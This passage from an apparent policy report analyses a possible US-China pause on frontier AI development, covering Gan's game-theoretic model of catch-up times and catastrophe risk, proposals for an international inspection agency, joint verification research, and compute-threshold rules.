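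The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, during which training runs would be confined to audited data centres and inspectors would count chips. Gan's example suggests that such a pause would need cheaper monitoring or other safeguards. One obvious safeguard would be to limit the growth of chip stocks. Gan takes that growth as given, but the catch-up time in his equations shortens because of it, so a complete freeze on computing power would keep that time at 12 months. A freeze would be expensive because it would also limit ordinary AI services.

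Whether an agreement can start also depends on how far behind the follower is and how much computing power it has. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at Gan's basic monitoring cost. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, it would have to be at least 11.6 months behind for an agreement to start, or 7.3 months behind if it had half the leader's computing power.

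Estimates of the real gap fall on both sides of these figures. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, while Trump claimed in September that the United States led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Gan's figures count months of progress during a very fast takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable with today's lead.

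Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He also assumed that monitoring never produces a false alarm and that the follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the frozen leader. In his main scenario, a follower that cheated from the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only reaching that milestone first matters, the follower has less reason to cheat.

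Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to enforce either. Gan's main example uses milder risks than his takeoff scenario implies. With the scenario's own risks, a race is so dangerous at first that a country would rather keep waiting than restart after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

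### When the first arrival does not end the danger

Gan's estimates of what a pause would achieve depend heavily on what happens after one country completes the takeoff. In his main version, the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps through a defensive intervention. In the other version, the second country continues until it finishes too.

| | First arrival ends the danger | Both countries finish |
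| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

These probabilities of catastrophe come from a scenario that already assumes a 75% risk if one country races at full speed. In the main version, pausing together for 12 months lowers the risk to 27%, hardly better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But a mutual pause can last longer. If the leader paused alone for more than 12 months, the follower would overtake it, whereas a mutual pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3%.

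A pause does much less good if the first arrival doesn't end the danger, because the follower still has to pass through the most dangerous levels of capability. The follower also gains safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader, and it moves slowly once it has little left to learn from the leader.

Safety knowledge matters more in this version. After a 12-month pause by the leader alone, the risk would fall from 94% to 62% if the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress. A government that expects both countries to finish should therefore care more about sharing safety methods than one that expects the winner to make everyone safe.

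The first country could probably end the danger only by gaining control over its rival's programme. A rival that expected this would have even more to lose by coming second, so it would be harder to persuade to pause. The assumption that makes Gan's pauses look most effective could therefore make them harder to agree on.

### Proposals for an inspection agency

Someone would have to carry out the required inspections. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that existing rules in the European Union, the United States and China rely on reports by developers, and argues that such reports cannot replace outside verification.

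Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI and monitor compliance. It could grow out of the network of government institutes, starting with evaluations and common safeguards and later moving on to monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

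China would have several reasons to object. It doesn't belong to the network, and an agency built from it would have American allies as its founders. Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so Beijing could see the chip agreement as the same policy under another name. The reward would also lose value as China's own chips improved, and it would give the United States, which designs most of the advanced chips, little reason to accept inspections itself.

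A body created jointly by the United States and China might be more acceptable. Scher suggests using inspectors from several signatory countries, and search warrants approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. These arrangements would protect each state from abuse, but every extra approval would take time and could warn the people under investigation.

An agency that only reports violations would be easier to agree on than one that can order a pause, as the network could under the conditional treaty. The United States and China would probably want to decide on pauses themselves. A reporting agency would then be useful mainly for giving both governments the same evidence quickly enough for them to act.

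### What Chinese and American researchers propose together

On 24 November 2026, three days before the planned second round of the official dialogue, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a study by twelve researchers, including some from both countries. It draws on past cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check. For example, "We develop AI safely" is too vague to check, but "No data centre has run an undeclared training run above 10²⁶ operations" is at least specific enough to test.

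Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches that could work together: oversight (such as resident inspectors), proofs (such as cryptographic evidence) and infrastructure (such as monitored chips and data centres). If one approach failed, another might still detect a violation, unless the same trick defeated both.

They are cautious about how soon this could happen. Some methods are more mature than others, and they think governments and companies would need more research and testing to find practical arrangements that both countries would accept. They also recommend attention to research on verification that both sides can trust.

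The study shows that researchers from the two countries can agree on a framework, but not that their governments would. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong also supports rigorous tests before release, followed by tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, CBS News reported. The Carnegie Endowment thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now, and suggests that each country advance safety separately.

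Countries can still begin preparing before they have an agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that checking AI development could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms control if countries prepared well. It recommends developing secure ways to inspect chips and building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

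### Could verification work without shared evaluations?

Countries can agree to limit computing power without agreeing on what any particular model can do. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy, discusses a rule under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring. Such a rule could give both sides warning even if they disagreed about the danger, provided neither expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance. It would also avoid much of the difficulty with elicitation, because inspectors would count operations instead of trying to bring out hidden abilities.

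The limit is hard to choose and to keep up to date. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could stay below a limit of 10²⁵ operations and still train a model that would once have needed 8 × 10²⁵. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites proposals to review the limit at least once a year or as often as every couple of months. Without evaluations, negotiators would have to guess how much to lower it.

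The two countries wouldn't necessarily need access to each other's unreleased models for this. Each could test its own models, and both could test public ones, using agreed methods. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed might be enough to support a common limit, but if one country secretly made a breakthrough in algorithms, the limit could become too high without the other knowing.

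Evaluations could also make an agreement easier to enforce. In the two-state model, evidence that raised both governments' estimates of p from 0.06 to 0.08 would reduce the detection needed from 67% to 25%. Monitoring that was too weak before the evaluation could then be good enough.

Ending a halt would be harder without shared evaluations. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose is meant to last until development can continue safely, so someone would eventually have to judge whether it can, which they couldn't do by counting chips. If the two governments had no tests they both accepted, the one that wanted to resume could claim the danger had passed, while the other could prolong the halt to protect its position.

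Under a conditional agreement, a pause starts only when a test finds something dangerous, so the results must be credible from the beginning. If the model belongs to one of the rivals and nobody else has seen it, the other government would need more than shared methods. It would also need access to the model, or confidence in a tester who had it. For the first agreement, a fixed limit on training compute would therefore be easier to check than a promise to pause after a bad result, though it would restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.
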